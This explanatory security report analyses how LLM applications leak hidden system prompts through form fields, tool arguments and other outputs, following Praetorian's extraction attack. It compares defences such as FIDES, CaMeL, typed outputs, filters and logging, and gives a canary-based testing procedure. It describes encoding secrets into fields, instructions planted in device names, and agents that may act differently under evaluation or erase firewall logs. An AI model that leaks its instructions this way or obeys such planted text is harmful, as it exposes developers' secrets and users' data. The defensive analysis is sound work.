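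In the type-restriction tests, performance fell more when the task relied more on the original wording. Two scores were enough to choose a product, but a bug report is much harder to reduce to a category, file numbers and line numbers, and the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still deceive the isolated model, for example into giving a bad product a 10.

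### What changes when the user is the attacker?

The defenses in the measured tests are all meant to protect a user from text that someone else wrote. That mainly requires integrity, meaning that untrusted text can't steer the agent's actions. Integrity also protects secrets from outsiders. In Jacob's calendar test, the injected emails contained instructions to obtain private appointments, and the attack failed because those instructions never reached the model that could read the calendar.

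In Praetorian's attack, the attacker was the user, who wanted the developer's instructions. No outsider's text was involved. These designs keep the prompt confidential from the user only if the developer sets them up to do so.

FIDES shows the problem most clearly because it explicitly treats user messages, system messages and tool descriptions as "trusted and public". If the form-filling assistant ran on FIDES with those settings, the encoded text in the email field would pass every check, because the system prompt would count as public and the request to copy it would come from a trusted person. CaMeL also trusts the user and the system prompt. In the version that Nikolaou and colleagues describe, any value the planning model writes directly into its plan counts as trusted, so the stolen text would presumably pass there too.

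The developer can change the labels. In FIDES, data derived from x and y gets a label that combines theirs:

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

When labels list permitted readers, combining two labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If only the developer may read the system prompt, and both the developer and the user may read the user's message, then only the developer may read anything a model writes after seeing both.

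The application would therefore have to block every field the user can see, even one that contains John's correct address. The label depends on what the model read, and software can't tell from a value whether the hidden text influenced it. A correct address could still encode one bit of the hidden text in its capitalization. So every output of a model that has read the prompt has to count as derived from the prompt, unless something limits what that output can contain.

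Using separate models satisfies this rule without blocking the form. The model that fills in the fields reads only the user's message and public instructions, so the user may read whatever it writes. To protect the prompt, the developer has to limit what the model that knows the prompt can tell the model that fills in the fields. Jacob's group restricts the opposite direction, limiting what the isolated model can tell the acting model and letting information flow freely the other way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly note that the isolated model in their email assistant can still hide sensitive data in a draft reply if it has received any.

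Closed types are another option. FIDES can include a value's type in its label, and it ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes/no through a fixed list to a string. A policy could then release a yes/no answer derived from the prompt and block a string. This ranking suits confidentiality better than Jacob's list of safe types, which allows integers because they can't express a command, even though an integer can encode a password. The FIDES planner that Costa and colleagues tested didn't enforce output types, so their results don't measure this feature. The label applies to a single value, so the developer also has to limit how many answers a user can collect.

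Under the policies from Kolluri's group, a tool can send data out if either the request came from a trusted context or every recipient is allowed to read the data. A malicious user meets the first condition just by asking, so to protect the system prompt, the developer would have to require the second.

Even with the right labels, FIDES guarantees only "explicit secrecy", which covers data that moves directly into an output but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. The choice among reply templates is a leak of this second kind. Costa's group considered a stronger guarantee, under which secret data couldn't affect anything the attacker sees, but judged it too restrictive because an agent that had read a secret could no longer call any tool with publicly visible effects.

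A less restrictive method by Siddiqui and colleagues works out which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone. A developer who kept the secret rules in a separate message could use this to fill in a form without the rules, though leaving them out from the start would be simpler.

### How good are the six published recommendations?

Praetorian ends its account of the attack with six recommendations. It doesn't report trying any of them on the application it tested, so we have to judge them by reasoning and by tests elsewhere.

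Its first suggestion is to check the type of every value the model writes, so that an email field accepts only email addresses. Every developer should do this, but it only narrows the channel unless the check also limits the model to fixed lists or copied values.

The second suggestion is a supervisor LLM that checks inputs for injection and outputs for leaks. An attacker can fool it, as they can any other reviewing model, so it narrows the write channel but doesn't close it.

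The third recommendation is to treat system prompts as secrets that attackers will target, and to keep sensitive logic and information out of them. Keeping sensitive content out is the most effective item in the list, and it makes treating the prompt as a secret much less important.

Praetorian also recommends monitoring for random-looking strings, unusual encodings and repeated requests with small variations. Monitoring detects leaks but doesn't close the channel, and the attacker may already have seen the first piece of text by the time an alert goes off. A paraphrase or a short secret may not trigger an alert.

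The firm uses "defense in depth" to mean that every field, log or file the model writes to should get the same protection as the chat. This is correct and is the main lesson of the case, but it leaves open which protection a developer should use.

The last recommendation is to put markers around the user's input and to use "security aware" prompt templates. The evidence for markers is poor. When Yu's group marked tool results as data, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 26% to 23% on gpt-oss-120b, from 22% to 13% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 30% to 25% on Qwen3-32B. These were injections by third parties, and markers probably help even less against a user. They are meant to make the model treat the marked text as data, but an assistant has to follow the user's requests to do anything, and that includes a request to add a user with a strange email address.

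*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* found defensive instructions in the prompt templates of about 52% of the applications that leaked. Such instructions therefore often fail, but the figure leaves out applications that didn't leak, so it can't show how many leaks the instructions prevent. Both measures are easy to add, and markers raised gpt-oss-120b's task completion rate from 62% to 70% when there was no attack, so there's little reason not to use both.

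None of the six recommendations separates the model that has the prompt in its context from the model that fills in the form. Separating them would probably have been a modest change for this application. Code could take the email address from the user's message, the device search could accept only devices in the inventory, and a second model with public instructions could fill in the name.

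## How should the defences be layered and tested?

Even if the developer of the form-filling assistant restricts its fields and gives the model that fills them only public instructions, a colleague could later add a free-text "notes" field or paste a password into those instructions, and the assistant could leak again. Security engineers plan for such mistakes with defence in depth, which means using several protections so that an attack has to get past all of them. This works only if the protections fail for different reasons.

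### What do three filters add up to?

Take three output filters that each miss 10% of the attempts to get hidden text out. If their misses are independent, the share of attempts that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and 1,000 attempts, that is 63%. The attacker reaches an even chance after 693.

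Even 0.1% is probably too low, because filters of the same kind tend to miss the same attempts. If all three search for the prompt's exact words, they might all miss the same 10% of attempts, such as those that ask for a translation. Together they would then let through 10%, the same as one filter alone, and an attacker who notices will ask only for translations. Three LLM reviewers have a similar problem if one piece of text can mislead all of them.

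A developer can measure how much the filters' misses overlap. If three filters each miss 100 out of 1,000 test attacks and fail independently, about one attack should get past all three. If 60 do, the filters share a weakness, and a fourth of the same kind would add little.

A restriction that closes a channel sets p to zero, so further attempts don't help. For channels that stay open, it helps to count failures. If the application suspends an account after ten blocked values, an attacker facing three independent filters has about a 1% chance of succeeding first, and would need about 70 accounts for an even chance. (Honest users mistype addresses, so the count should ignore obvious typing errors.)

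### A layered design for the form-filling assistant

In this example, the assistant sends new accounts to another company's directory service and reads the device names that its searches return. A visitor can therefore plant instructions by renaming her laptop. The table shows what each layer does against the three attackers.

| Layer | Malicious user | Visitor who plants text | Directory company | What remains |
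|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer secrets in the input | Removes what he wants | Same | Same | Data the task needs |
| Restricted types | Cuts most fields to a few bits | Same | Same | The name field, and choices among values |
| Checks before a write | Block plain copies | Also block actions the user may not take | Block plain copies | Encoded text, and wrong values in the right format |
| Network rules | No effect | Keep text from her server | No effect | Permitted sites that pass text on |
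| Logs | Show repeated attempts | Show blocked connections | Show unusually long values | Leaks that look normal |
| Limits on repetition | Slow him down | Little effect | Little effect | Short secrets |

The developer first moves passwords and rules about who may add users out of the model's input and into ordinary code. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide, also advises keeping authorisation requirements and hints about roles out of tool descriptions. This layer fails when someone puts a secret back, so software should scan the instructions for passwords whenever they change.

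The next layer restricts the role, device and email fields, leaving only the name as free text. It fails when a developer adds a field and forgets to restrict it, which is a different mistake from leaving a password in the prompt.

Ordinary code then checks each value before it reaches the screen or a tool. It tests the format and length, searches for canaries, and confirms that the user is allowed to take the action. The permission check has to run every time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies, warns that an attacker can exploit an outdated approval if software checks permissions only at start-up. Encoded text can get past the canary search, but only the name field has much room for it. The model that writes names has no developer secrets to encode, so an attacker would need two unrelated mistakes at once.

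Network rules are the fourth layer. The assistant's server may contact only the directory and the inventory, and its web page may load images only from that server. On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advised denying AI agents' connections by default where possible and permitting the ones a task requires, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The permitted list has to include the directory company, so only the earlier layers limit what that company receives.

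The log should record every value the model writes, who asked for it and where it went. David C suggests that developers may also need to log the model's full input and output, but such a log holds all the hidden text in one place. HackerDNA reports that OWASP's 2026 list includes logs among the places where sensitive information leaks. Few people should be able to read the log, and the model shouldn't be able to change it. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

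Finally, the application limits repetition. It should count filled forms as well as chat messages, because one message that fills in 20 forms gives the attacker 20 values to read. An expert cited by ReversingLabs, a software-security company, similarly recommends per-user and per-session budgets and limits on tool calls. Invicti reports that OWASP no longer considers it sufficient to cap the number of requests. OWASP is concerned about cost, because one request can trigger a lot of computation, but the same reasoning applies to leaks.

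### What does an extraction look like in the logs?

Praetorian's method would leave a series of nearly identical requests from one account, each with a higher starting position than the last. The same field would receive a random-looking value each time.

Ordinary work can look much the same. An administrator adding several new employees may enter consecutive staff numbers, and some privacy services give people random-looking email addresses. A user whose request keeps failing will reword it several times. The company's own automated tests may do all of this every night.

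Whether the forms are submitted is probably a better signal. The administrator clicks "Add" on most of them, but a thief has no reason to, so an account that fills in thirty forms and submits none is worth investigating. The thief could submit them to blend in, but that would create thirty accounts with strange names.

Software can also join all the values from one account in order, decode them and search the result for the prompt. This finds a canary split between two values. The search can run after the user has seen the output, so it has time to try many more decodings than a live filter, but some text has already leaked by the time it raises an alarm.

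David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. In this assistant, the equivalent signs are rejected values and a run of generic help messages. The visitor's attempts would appear as blocked connections to an unfamiliar server. If the directory company added a parameter to its tool, software could detect that the definition no longer matched the one the developer approved.

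Someone has to be able to act on a serious alarm. The NCSC advised in August that staff should be able to halt an agent immediately, including by cutting its network access, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

### How can a team test its own system?

There doesn't seem to be a standard test for hidden text in outputs other than chat, but a team can base one on how these leaks work and run it on a copy of the system that contains only invented data.

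1. List every place the model can write to and everyone who can read it. The list should include tool arguments, error reports and automatic emails, since a welcome email that repeats the name field shows that field to the new user. HackerDNA recommends tracing output to browsers, terminals, log viewers, email templates and database queries. The choice of reply template belongs on the list too.
2. Plant a canary in the system prompt, and different ones in the tool definitions and retrieved documents, so that a match shows which text leaked. Add an invented fact as well, such as a name for the office cat. A fact can survive a paraphrase that leaves out the random string.
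3. Use the assistant normally, because models sometimes leak without an attacker. Then attack it from each position. Ask for hidden text as the value of every parameter, plant the same request in a device name, and connect a test tool that records its arguments.
4. Search every place on the list for the canaries in plain form, in Base64 and hexadecimal, reversed, with symbols between the characters, and split across several values. Search the data the application sent, since the screen may cut it off.
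5. Run the same requests many times with two system prompts that differ only in one secret, and compare everything an attacker could see. If the results differ systematically, the channel is open even if no canary appeared. This can reveal a leak through the choice of template, which a canary search would miss.
6. Switch off one layer at a time and repeat the attacks, to see whether the other layers stop them without it.
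7. Repeat the test after adding any tool or field, and after changing the model, the framework or the display.

An attack that fails every time in testing may still succeed after deployment. If it fails in all n independent runs, the team can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 3/n. After 300 failed runs, that limit is 1%, but at a 1% success rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed runs, and these cover only the attacks the team thought of. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that LLM agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

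The code is better evidence of whether a channel is closed than any number of test runs. A reviewer can check that the role field accepts only its four options, whatever the model writes.

### How far does official guidance cover these outputs?

In official advice, David C tells developers to rely mainly on safeguards that don't use an LLM, and to accept that some risk will remain. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for an LLM. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly points companies that deploy agents to established controls such as validating inputs and outputs.

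Much of this guidance focuses on what an attacker can make the model do. David C measures the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For Praetorian's target, that measure shows almost no impact, because the user was already entitled to fill in the form. It leaves out the actual harm, which came from what the model had read.

He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. This works for Praetorian's case if privileges include what the model may read. The user isn't entitled to the developer's secrets, so a model that processes the user's message shouldn't have them either. The post covers logging of tool calls but doesn't discuss rendering or rate limits.

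Another check, Willison's "lethal trifecta", has a similar gap. The trifecta is an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. The most damaging attacks fail if any one of the three is removed, and HackerDNA reports that OWASP's 2026 list cites the trifecta as a check before deployment. Praetorian's target could have passed, because the leak needed only a form on the user's screen and no outside connection. The check helps against the visitor with the laptop but not against a user who wants the prompt.

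OWASP covers more kinds of output, but spreads them over several entries. According to HackerDNA, the entry on sensitive information covers reasoning, logs, tool arguments and the timing of responses. Invicti says the entry on improper output handling now includes programs that automatically fetch URLs in a model's reply. Neither company's summary mentions form fields, though the wording about tool arguments could include them.

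OWASP keeps a separate list of risks for agents. Its announcement (OWASP, 2025) describes hidden prompts that made assistants silently send data out, and agents that used legitimate tools destructively. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises the list by saying that agents' failures are rarely "bad output" and are instead bad outcomes. That distinction doesn't help much with leaks, because the output is the bad outcome.

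MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, comes closest to describing a write primitive. Its entry *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes how an attacker can get sensitive information encoded in the parameters of tools that can write. Its examples include emails, documents, customer records and generated videos. But in this entry the data goes to a location the attacker controls, which fits a third party better than a user reading his own screen.

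Two other MITRE ATLAS entries cover parts of the problem. *LLM Response Rendering* deals with images that load without a click. *Extract LLM System Prompt* lists prompt injection and configuration files as ways to get a prompt, but doesn't specify where an injected model would write it.

ATLAS may be less useful for choosing defences. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of its data, lists no defence for the rendering entry, although Microsoft restricted which images Bing Chat could load in 2023. It lists three defences for prompt extraction, including guardrails against harmful inputs and guidelines that tell the model to refuse. The copy may be out of date, but a team that followed it would rely on defences that attackers often get past by rewording the request.
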